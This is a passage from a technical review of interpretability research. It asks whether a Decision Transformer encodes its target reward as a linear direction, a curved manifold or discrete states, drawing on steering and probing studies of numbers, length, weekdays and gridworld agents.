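The unedited model puts the population of the town of Zittau at 40,000. The first step upwards in the published series gives 10 million, and further steps give 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model tends to answer with numbers that were frequent in its training text, since 1.3 billion was once China's population and 7.5 billion was the world's. If so, some of the plateaus arise when the model turns an internal quantity into words, and the quantity could be smoother than the answers. A Decision Transformer for Atari games has a similar bottleneck, because it must pick one of a few buttons.

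Directions that predicted a property better did not always control the answer better. Elevation had by far the worst $R^2$, but edits along its direction changed the answers in a highly consistent order, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Population was much easier to predict, but the correlation for its edits was 0.65.

The directions were also not fully specific to the properties they were named after. Edits along the birth-year direction also changed answers about death years, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, because people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, edits affected unrelated properties nearly as much as the intended one (0.53 against 0.65 on average), and Heinzerling and Inui suspect that several properties share a direction that represents "larger number". A Decision Transformer also receives the timestep, which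 varies with the return, so a direction that seems to encode reward could partly encode the timestep.

### Does the network calculate with the position?

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) set a harder test than asking for a birth year and getting the edited year back. They asked models to make comparisons, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They fitted directions for birth year, death year and latitude in the same way, then pushed the second name along the first direction for each attribute. In Llama 3 8B this flipped many more yes-or-no answers than a push in a random direction did, and birth years gave the same result in two other models. So the models use the position to make comparisons as well as to report a value. For latitude the advantage over random pushes was small, but the model could barely answer those questions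 even before the push, getting at most 56% right. The experiment counts any flipped answer, so it can't show whether a larger push has a proportionally larger effect.

Addition offers a sharper test because the correct size of the effect is known. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave three language models 9,000 addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the right number. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did no better, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that the representation is linear or nearly so. The same result would also occur if the activations held only a rough estimate of the number's size.

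Zhu and colleagues next edited Mistral-7B's activations in six consecutive layers, pushing them along the direction that predicts the model's own answer. With the best choice of layers, the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. They counted any larger number as a success, so the result supports the view that moving along the direction increases the answer, but it gives little evidence about how precisely the increase can be controlled.

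Another of their experiments shows that a model may not use a value that a probe can read from its activations. They ran the model on 9999 + 1234 and copied the activation at the last 9 into a run on 5678 + 1234, replacing the activation at the 8. A probe can read the whole number, 9999, from the copied activation, but the answer rose only from 6912 to 6913, as if the final digit had changed from 8 to 9. The model was adding digits, and the ordered representation of the whole number at that token had no visible effect on the sum. A language model that reads its target reward as text could take the same shortcut, but a Decision Transformer could not, because it receives its return as one quantity rather than as digits.

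### From facts to commands

All of these numbers are facts or sums that a language model has to state correctly, whereas a target reward is an instruction. That weakens the analogy in one way and strengthens it in another.

A language model that learns birth years must eventually output them, and its training loss penalises wrong ones. A Decision Transformer only has to predict actions, so if the same action is best for target returns of 50 and 70, nothing in its loss requires the network to distinguish the two targets. However, a language model has to work out the order of the years from scattered text, while a Decision Transformer receives returns as numbers already in order and only has to preserve that order.

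*Neural Transparency* (2025) used prompts that asked a chatbot to show a personality trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts for each level. The position of the model's activations along a direction for that trait rose roughly linearly with the requested level. This is the closest parallel to a model encoding a requested reward as a position along one direction, but another language model wrote the prompts, so the network received each level as prose rather than as a number fed in directly.

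In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track emotions such as fear and calm. They then wrote prompts in which a user reports having taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose approached dangerous levels, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell. Changing a single number in the input thus produced a graded change inside the network. However, the dose isn't an instruction to the model, and the directions track how dangerous it is, which need not rise in proportion to the number of milligrams.

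### Output length

Length is a better stand-in for reward than a birth year, because a user can request a length and the model has to produce it over many steps. A model asked for a nine-word summary has to track how many words remain, much as a return-to-go counts down during a game.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models shorten sentences under three kinds of prompt: one that gave no length, one that gave the number of words to delete, and one that also gave the length of the original and the number of words to keep. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the activations at each generated token, how many tokens the model had produced so far. Its predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.99 in several models when it used the output of the second attention layer.

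That figure has limited relevance to reward because the probe predicts how many tokens have already been written, not the length requested, and a transformer needs to know its position in the text for many other reasons. The probe was also nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that length lies along a direction. No single unit came close to the probe's accuracy. The best of the 5,120 units in that layer of Llama-2-13B had an $R^2$ of 0.38 with the most detailed prompt and 0.11 with the prompt that gave no length.

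The edits are more telling. Moon and colleagues multiplied the units most related to length by various factors while the model wrote. With the most detailed prompt, positive factors tended to shorten the summaries and negative ones to lengthen them. In one example the normal summary had 7 words:

| Factor applied to the ten most length-related units | Words in the summary |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 |
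| 1 (no change) | 7 |
| −5 | 10 |
| −10 | 19 |

The same factors applied to the ten least related units left the summary unchanged, so a few units influence length, and in a consistent order. But the effect is lopsided, and the 19-word summary repeats most of the original sentence. With the two less detailed prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. The edits also didn't work in several newer models, whose attention layers share some of their internal vectors, until Moon and colleagues trained those models further on the task. Controlling length this way may therefore depend on how much the training made length matter.

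### What happens when the target return changes

The direct evidence comes from the original Decision Transformer experiments of 2021, in which Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and plotted the average return the model obtained. Target and obtained returns were highly correlated in every task, and they matched almost perfectly in the Atari game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. Later studies found a much weaker response to the target in other settings, but these plots remain the best behavioural evidence that the model treats the target as a graded variable.

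The training data helped because it included poor, middling and better performance, so most of the intermediate targets had already appeared in training. The robot models learned from the stored experience of an agent trained until it was moderately good, and the Atari models learned from a sample of another agent's experience throughout its training.

In Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked the model for a higher reward than the best game in the data and got it, which they describe as extrapolation. This would fit a reward encoded as a position on a line, since a line extends beyond the trained range, whereas a table of stored responses has no entry there. But the model might also have beaten the best recorded game by joining good stretches from several games. The result may also not hold for other tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that too high a target may take the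 model outside the range of its data.

Even perfect tracking would not show that the network represents reward as a graded quantity, partly because scores are averaged over games. Suppose a model has only two ways of playing, one that scores 50 and one that scores 90, and a higher target makes the better one more likely. At a target of 70, it might play each way in half of its games and average exactly 70, even though every game scores either 50 or 90.

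The other reason is that the return-to-go shrinks as the model scores. In a game where every move can earn 10 points, a model could score whenever its return-to-go is above zero and otherwise do nothing. Given a target of 50, it would score five times and stop, and given a target of 70, it would score seven times. The response curve would be perfectly straight and every game would hit its target, but at any moment the model would be in one of only two states. A thermostat similarly holds a room at any chosen temperature with a heater that is either on or off.

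To rule this out, a researcher would have to look at single decisions rather than totals. The simplest way is to hold a recorded stretch of play fixed and add the same amount $g$ to every return in the model's window, which is how Yang and Zhang represent a change of target. If the one-direction view is right, the vector at the state token should move steadily along $u$ as $g$ grows, and the robot's next movement should change gradually. If the model works like the thermostat, both could stay the same over a wide range of $g$ and then jump.

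## The view that reward becomes a position on a curve

As the target rises, the vector at the state token might turn instead of moving steadily in one direction. The activations for targets of 50, 70 and 90 would still come in order, but along a bent path, so the point halfway between 50 and 90 would not be the point for 70. In the formula for the one-direction view, a curve $c$ replaces the term $f(R)\,u$:

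$$h(R, s) \approx h_0(s) + c(R)$$

Researchers call such a curve a representation manifold. In normal use the model produces activations only near the curve, so training has not shaped how later layers respond to activations far from it. A straight line between two points on the curve can pass through that region, and a vector placed there may lead to behaviour that no target reward would produce.

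The evidence comes from studies of numbers, character counts, ages and letters in language models, and of a car's position in a simulated game. None of them examined a reward input, so they bear on reward only by analogy.

### Why a curve can be more useful than a line

Suppose a network arranges targets from 0 to 100 around half a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring targets stay close, 0 and 100 end up on opposite sides, and all the vectors have the same length, so dividing by the length doesn't change their spacing. A later layer can also use a weighted sum of coordinates to pick out a target in the middle of the range, such as 50, because the coordinate along the direction of 50 is largest at 50. If the targets were on a line, any weighted sum would peak at one end.

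The weakness of this arrangement is that 50 and 51 are only 0.03 apart. The network can separate them by adding a second circle, in two more dimensions, that the vector goes round once every 10 points:

$$c(R) = \left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi R}{200},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi R}{200},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi R}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi R}{10}\right]$$

The table compares the distances between targets on a straight line of length 2, on the slow circle alone, and on both circles together.

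| Difference between targets | Straight line | Slow circle | Both circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.157 | 2.006 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The sinusoidal code for prices has the same trade-off. The fast circle moves neighbours about 20 times farther apart, but it also places targets that differ by 10 closer together than neighbours. Coordinates that repeat with a fixed period are usually called Fourier features.

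Moving in a straight line between two targets' codes quickly goes wrong. The targets 0 and 10 share a point on the fast circle, so the vector halfway between their codes has that point too. The code for 5 is on the opposite side of the circle. A later layer that relied on the fast circle would therefore treat the halfway vector as 0 or 10 instead of 5.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn codes of this kind for ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations for successive numbers contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, on top of a component that rose almost in a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

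$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. A circle combined with a steady advance makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. On such a coil a network can add two numbers by adding their angles, just as a clock hand at 4 that moves on by 5 reaches 9. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last token, and MLPs in the middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum.

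Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by running the model on a different problem, replacing an activation with the helix's fit for the original number, and measuring how much this raised the score of the original answer. They also tried this with a polynomial that has the same number of terms but traces a smooth curve without repeating waves.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Polynomial |
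|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

The model relies mostly on the waves for addition and subtraction. For multiplication and division, adding the waves to a smooth curve makes almost no difference, so which part of the geometry matters depends on what the model is doing with the number.

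*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the same 63 frequencies were strongest in all of them. Probes built from sine waves recovered numbers left out of the probes' training data, in most cases with over 90% accuracy. Pushing a model's activation towards the sinusoidal code for the right answer corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This shows that later layers can use the code, but because the researchers supplied the right answer, it doesn't show that the model had computed it.

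Some models' mistakes also fit a periodic code. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) examined products in which Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong. The wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of these errors, compared with 44.4% for random guessing. A wave with period 2 encodes whether a digit is odd or even. The small Llama and Gemma models tested in the paper did not show this pattern.

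These waves probably have little to do with reward. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit numbers written in decimal digits, and the main component of GPT-J's encoding of numbers has a sharp discontinuity at 100, where a third digit appears. A Decision Transformer doesn't receive the return as digits, and the best move rarely depends on whether the return is even.

### Counting characters in a line

A better comparison for reward is a quantity that isn't written in digits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, subtract that from the width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. The number of characters remaining decreases like a return-to-go, but the model has to work it out from the text.

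A linear probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, better than any result in the birth-year study, even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve. The probe's accuracy alone would not reveal this curve, which needs six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in those averages. Ten internal features cover different parts of the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, with about two active at a time, and the ranges widen at higher counts, rather like the divisions of a logarithmic scale.

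Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not be enough. If 150 counts lay along a single ray, the network would have to use very long vectors for the high counts or place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. Normalization makes this worse, because a ray covers at most half a turn once all vectors have the same length.

The other reason is that a network can rotate a curve. To detect the end of a line, an attention head has to compare the count with the width. If each were a single coordinate, the attention score would be their product, which keeps growing as the line gets longer. If each is a curve, the head can rotate one so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, and the score peaks shortly before the line is full.

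The model uses this curve. Near the end of one line with 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, changing only the six dimensions of the curve. This changed whether the model broke the line or continued with the word "aluminum". They always inserted points from the curve, so the experiment doesn't show what moving in a straight line between two counts would do.

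A network can build such a curve from nearly straight pieces. In the first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the output of each main counting head lies almost along a single ray, but the sum of these outputs is curved. By analogy, one attention layer could turn a linear reward embedding into a curve if several heads responded to different ranges of the return and each wrote in its own direction.

A curve seems to bend more when the model has to tell more values apart. For the number of characters remaining, Gurnee and colleagues looked only at values below 40, and two dimensions capture 92% of the variation. A game with only a few distinguishable skill levels might need a curve that bends even less.

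Curves also don't appear for every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They report one-dimensional manifolds for bracket nesting depth and table column, but no coherent one for the size of numbers. The bracket result is weaker than it sounds, because in the Gemma-2-2B layer they plot, depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical directions and only depth 0 stands apart. That layer seems to encode whether a token is inside a bracket more than how deeply it is nested.

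### Steering along the curve and across it

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the straight path. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple problems whose answers were ages, letters, weekdays or months. One prompt gave Alice's age, stated that Bob was a few years older, and asked for Bob's age.

They then fitted two curves for each task. For the activation curve, they took the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged those with the same correct answer. For ages, this gave 91 points, one for each age from 10 to 100, and they fitted a smooth curve through them. For the behaviour curve, they used the model's outputs, each a list of probabilities with one for every possible age and one for all other words combined. They took the square root of each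 probability, which puts the lists on a sphere where ordinary distance measures how much two lists differ. They then averaged the lists with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

For every pair of answers, they compared the distance in activation space with the distance along the behaviour curve. They measured activation distance both along the activation curve and in a straight line. The last two columns of the table come from the steering experiment described below.

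| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, curved steering | Deviation, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |

The two correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look because the researchers supplied the order of the ages and letters. The distance along a path through 91 points grows with the number of points passed, so two such paths would agree closely even if the points on each were scattered at random, as long as the steps were of similar length. The low straight-line correlations show that straight-line distance poorly predicts how many ages lie between two activations, but scattered points would also produce low correlations.

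The steering experiments are stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps and recorded the output probabilities at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, but along the straight line the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call teleportation. In some tasks, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer near the middle of the straight path.

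The deviation in the table is the sum, over the 50 steps, of the outputs' distances from the nearest point on the behaviour curve. It was 2.8 times larger on average for straight steering. The smooth passage through the weekdays may be partly misleading, since Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

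The comparison between steering along the curve and steering in a straight line has a flaw that the main results don't reveal. For the curve, the researchers changed only the 64 dimensions that contain it and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. For the straight line, they replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which also erased other information about the prompt. That loss could have caused some of the unnatural outputs. A fairer test would draw the straight line inside the same 64 dimensions.

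Another experiment in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers chose a series of outputs along the behaviour curve and used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight path. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve. For letters, the activation curve accounted for 78% of the variation in the path, against 23% for a straight line. For ages, the closest of the four tasks to a numerical target, the curve accounted for less than half of the variation (47%, against 24% for a straight line).

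They also trained a recurrent network, which is not a transformer, to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement-learning task in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. Steering along the fitted curve made the car in the predicted frames climb the hill smoothly. Steering in a straight line made the car blur or appear in an ambiguous place, then jump to its destination. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the usual setting of a Decision Transformer, but they steered the car's position, which is visible in the frame, and not a reward.

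### A straight move that gets the average right

In the ages task, the model outputs the quantity itself. *The Shape of Beliefs*, by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), comes a little closer to reward, because the steered quantity shapes a whole distribution of possible outputs. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had nearly the same mean and spread as that distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's activations lay along a curve.

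The researchers then tried to move the model's predictions from an average of 300 to 500. They added half the difference between the mean activations for 700 and 300, as in the earlier recipe for steering from a target of 50 to 70. The predictions reached an average of 500, but their spread became much too wide. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the average moved and the spread stayed close to 100.

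Averaging doesn't have to widen a prediction. The logarithm of a normal distribution's probability depends on the squared distance from its average, and

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2\right] = (x-500)^2 + 40{,}000$$

The constant disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If a straight move averaged the log-probabilities of two perfect bell curves, the result would be another bell curve centred on 500 with the same spread. The widening therefore comes from how this model encodes its predictions, and it might not occur in another model.

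The model can also produce wide predictions on its own. When a list switched abruptly from an average of 300 to 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A straight move may therefore put the model into something like its own uncertainty about which source the numbers come from.

Sarfati and colleagues also found the bend with probes. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs, but its accuracy fell steadily on pairs farther along the curve. The same test would be easy to run for reward. If a probe trained to distinguish a target of 50 from 55 failed to distinguish 85 from 90, the direction that encodes reward would have turned between those two ranges.

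### When a straight move still works

Straight steering can still work on a curve if later layers use only one direction of it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers were curved, but swapping only their positions along one direction often changed which number the model chose. An attention head copies the first number's position to the second number's token, and MLPs compare the two there. Moving within the plane formed by these two positions changed the model's answers predictably, although the plane has only 2 of the 3,584 available dimensions.

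Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, found that a line and a curve had different roles in a much smaller model, a one-layer attention model trained to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The embeddings' component along one direction increased with the number and determined which item the model selected as largest. The remaining, curved part determined which number it reported. Replacing the curved part with that of a larger number changed the reported number at 92% of the relevant positions, while replacing the straight part did so at under 1%. Replacing the straight part instead made the model keep selecting the altered item after a larger one had appeared, though at only 40% of the positions where it should have.

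This suggests that the curve's importance depends on how a Decision Transformer uses reward. If the model only needs to distinguish more reward from less, a single direction may carry everything that affects its actions, and any curvature around that direction would be harmless. But if its play at 70 isn't a blend of its play at 50 and 90, later layers have to distinguish 70 from both lower and higher values, and moving the activation in a straight line could miss the representation of 70.

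### What a curve would mean for steering reward

For the robot-control Decision Transformer, the input computation alone makes steering along a straight line inaccurate. In the earlier example, where layer normalization bends the straight reward embedding into an arc, returns of 0 and 10 have coordinates (0, 1) and (0.981, 0.196) along $w$ and $b$. Their midpoint, (0.490, 0.598), points in the same direction as the vector for a return of 1.6. Someone who added half the difference to the vector for 0, expecting a return of 5, would therefore be requesting a return of only 1.6.

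On this arc, only the requested amount is wrong, since the next normalization would restore the vector's length and make it a valid request for 1.6. Deeper layers could add bends in other dimensions, in which case the halfway vector might not match any return. An Atari model, which assigns a probability to every button, might respond like the number-predicting model and spread its probability too widely. An average score near 70 could hide the problem, as it could for a model that has only two ways of playing.

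A network may therefore have a graded representation of reward even if steering with the halfway vector fails. To test for one, a researcher could record the activation at a real target of 70 and insert it in place of the halfway vector. If the recorded activation produced medium play and the halfway vector did not, the activations for different targets would lie on a curve that the model uses.

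## The view that reward becomes a set of separate states

A network might instead keep a few ways of playing and use the target only to choose among them. The vector at the state token would then stay still while the target moves within a range and jump when the target enters the next range:

$$h(R, s) \approx h_0(s) + v_{k(R)}(s)$$

Here $k(R)$ is the index of the range that contains $R$, and each range has its own vector $v$ in each situation. If two ranges met at 65, targets of 70 and 90 would both fall in the upper range and give the same vector. A transformer with a linear reward embedding is continuous, so each jump would be a steep ramp, but a narrow enough ramp has the same practical effect.

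The most direct evidence comes from *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, in which Bloom analyzed a working reward input component by component. The other evidence concerns weekdays and digits in language models, so it applies to reward only by analogy.

### A game with three kinds of ending

In Bloom's game, an agent on a small grid has to reach a green goal square while obstacles move around at random. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the game with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns a positive reward that shrinks with every step taken, so it is always less than 1. An agent that survives until time runs out gets 0. All the reward comes at the end, so the return-to-go stays the same throughout a game.

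The model has one layer, with two attention heads and an MLP. It receives only the current return and the current view of the grid, and it chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Because Bloom removed tanh and layer normalization, the reward embeddings still lie on a straight line when they reach the attention heads.

When Bloom asked this model for returns across the whole range, the response curve came out S-shaped. At a target of −1 the agent reliably crashed, at 0 it usually survived without reaching the goal, and near 1 it reliably reached the goal. The behaviour behind these three results differs in kind:

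| Square ahead | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Turns | Turns | Turns |
| Obstacle | Walks into it | Turns | Turns |
| Goal | Turns | Turns | Walks into it |

Bloom describes these as rules that combine a return with a feature of the view to give an action, such as "low return, obstacle ahead, go forward". Raising the target return switches off one behavior between −1 and 0 and switches on another between 0 and 0.9, rather than gradually changing how the agent acts.

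However, the game itself accounts for much of the S shape. No single game can end with a score between −1 and 0, so the training data contained no such returns. A model given a target of −0.5 could reach it only on average, for example by crashing in half of its games. Low positive returns are possible, because a slow agent earns less, but they were rare in the data. When the target was 0.3, the model tended to score closer to 0.8.

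Bloom at first partly attributed this to the moving obstacles, which make it hard to finish in an exact number of steps. A reader objected that chance delays should average out over many games. Bloom agreed that they might with unlimited data, but suspected that the model had seen too few slow successes, and that training penalized finishing at the wrong time very little compared with crashing when it should have succeeded. If so, the model merged 0.3 with 0.8 because training gave it little pressure to separate them. A model trained on a game with many examples at every score could learn to distinguish them.

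### How a graded push turns into rules

The reward input in this model starts out as a continuous signal. Bloom found that the return's embedding has a dot product of about 1.13 with the direction that favours moving forward over turning right, and about −0.16 with the direction that favours right over left. If an attention head copied the return to the state token unchanged, each extra unit of return would raise the score for forward, relative to right, by about 1.13.

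The view of the grid affects the same score. In Bloom's rough estimates, a wall in the square ahead contributes −3.17, an obstacle 0.14 and the goal 1.42. The simplest model of how reward might influence the choice adds 1.13 times the return to the contribution from the view, and a positive total means "go forward".

| Square ahead | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | −4.30 | −3.17 | −2.15 |
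| Obstacle | −0.99 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Goal | 0.29 | 1.42 | 2.44 |

These totals match the real behaviour for walls. At a target of −1, the return and the wall both push against moving forward, which may be why the agent doesn't crash into walls to get a score of −1. The totals are wrong for obstacles at every target, and wrong for the goal at −1 and 0. For obstacles they are backwards, since asking for more reward would make a crash more likely.

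The one-direction formula, $h_0(s) + f(R)\,u$, can't describe the model's final vector, whatever numbers are used. As the target return rises from −1 to 0.9, the score for forward relative to right has to go up when the goal is ahead and down when an obstacle is ahead. (The scores for left and right rise and fall together in this model, so comparing forward with right is enough.) The model reads its action from the final vector with a linear layer, so a term that depends only on the return would move this relative score the same way in both cases. The return and the view therefore have to interact before the final vector.

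To find out where, Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average, so that the component no longer responded to the input:

| Component replaced | What changed |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | At −1, the agent entered the goal from above |
| Head 1 | At 0.9, the agent walked into obstacles |
| MLP | At −1, the agent approached the goal from the left |

Each component seems to block certain actions over only part of the reward range. Head 1 stops the agent from hitting obstacles when the reward is set to 0 or above, but it doesn't push the agent into them when the reward is set to −1. The model also uses different components to avoid the same goal square from two sides, which looks more like a collection of stored cases than a general preference for a low score.

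Bloom was able to explain head 1 in more detail. This head places less weight on the return token when the square ahead isn't empty. This removes the return's push towards moving forward, and what the head copies from the state token instead pushes against moving forward. As the earlier arithmetic on attention showed, such a shift can be gradual or abrupt, depending on how steeply the attention score varies with the return, which Bloom does not report.

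The boundaries don't seem to be fixed. In the examples for head 1, the agent avoids obstacles only once the return exceeds about 0.2 or 0.3, but according to the summary of its behaviour, it already avoids them at 0. One would expect the boundary to move with the situation if the model weighed a graded return against what is ahead, rather than using a lookup table that switches at the same return everywhere.

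The agent has only three possible actions, so even a smoothly changing score produces an abrupt change in behaviour when it crosses zero. Bloom's results are therefore stronger evidence for separate behaviours than for separate internal states. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and chose training settings to make the network easy to interpret. The input format also distorted what the model learned, because it encoded an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, making an obstacle's input value three quarters of the goal's. Bloom later got mostly similar results with a better format.

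### A larger model with a memory

A follow-up, Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023), introduced MemoryDT, a model with three layers, layer normalization and a window of nine steps. Its agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor, and earns a reward for turning towards the matching object at the end. The return again enters the model as a number that multiplies one learned vector.

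With a target return of 0.90, MemoryDT walked to the matching object, but with a target of 0 it followed the same route and then turned to the wrong one. In one arrangement, a target near 0.9 left its choice of direction uncertain, and it turned back to face the first object before choosing. With a target of 0, it headed for the wrong object 88% of the time without turning back. The attention pattern of a first-layer head also changed sharply between the two targets.

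Treating the return as a label suited the training data. A third of the recorded games came from a skilled agent, and the other two thirds came from the same agent choosing its actions much more randomly. The model had learned to distinguish success from failure, but Bloom reports that it had not learned that faster successes earned slightly more than slower ones.

Attempts to find where in the model the return takes effect were inconclusive. Bloom patched activations between runs with returns of 0 and 0.90. Patching one MLP restored 87% of the difference in the model's preference, but patching the next restored none of it, which Bloom found odd enough to suspect a mistake.

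The strongest claim for separate states is a sentence in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom, 2023). Under plans for future work, it mentions unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of return. The lookup-like view predicts this, but the paper gives no data for it. The published experiments compare only returns of 0 and 0.892, which can't distinguish separate states from a continuous encoding because two values would look equally distinct under either.

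For comparison, Bloom also found a direction in the embeddings in the same post that separates "key" from "ball" as the first object, and pushed the activation along it while keeping the return fixed. In some situations the model's preference for left over right followed an S-shaped curve, and in others it looked closer to a straight line. One network can thus respond to the same internal quantity in both ways, depending on the rest of its input. MemoryDT also didn't follow a simple table of rules. At the high return, changing the object should always reverse the turn, but for one arrangement of the targets it didn't.

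### Weekdays as seven states

The way language models represent weekdays shows how an orderly curve can connect states with nothing meaningful between them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) described weekdays as a ring in activation space, in calendar order. They also found that phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's vector towards the previous day. If the ring represented time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday could stand for Monday night.

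Gupta and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B. Using simple sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they averaged the activations for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the vector for the day around this curve in equal steps. When they steered at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They also measured how far a tiny push at layer 2 moved the layer 28 vector at the end of the sentence. The regions where it moved little formed seven spokes running outward from the centre of the curve, one through each day.

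The contrast between days and gaps grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, because changes so close to the output pass almost directly into the next-word scores. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered at layer 28, so the smooth weekday steering they reported is inconclusive. On their prompts, steering at layer 2 again produced steps.

How step-like is the response? Gupta and colleagues report the ratio $r$ between the sensitivity in the gaps and the sensitivity at the days. If sensitivity rises and falls between two days like a sine wave, then moving a quarter of the way to the next day produces this share of the total change:

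$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

An even response would give 25%, and a hard switch would give nearly 0%.

| Model | Ratio for pushes along the ring | Ratio for all directions combined | Estimated change after a quarter of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 | 13% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 | 23% |

By this estimate, the transitions between steps are gradual in the two newer models, and GPT-2 XL has almost no steps. The real profile may be sharper than a sine wave, but these ratios alone don't imply seven completely separate states.

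The tests of whether the gaps between days on the ring encode anything are more persuasive. Gupta and colleagues first tested the time of day, using sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday." Nearly all the variation with the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. Clock times moved a day's vector around the ring by 6.3 degrees at most, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. In a sentence about when a train leaves, steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

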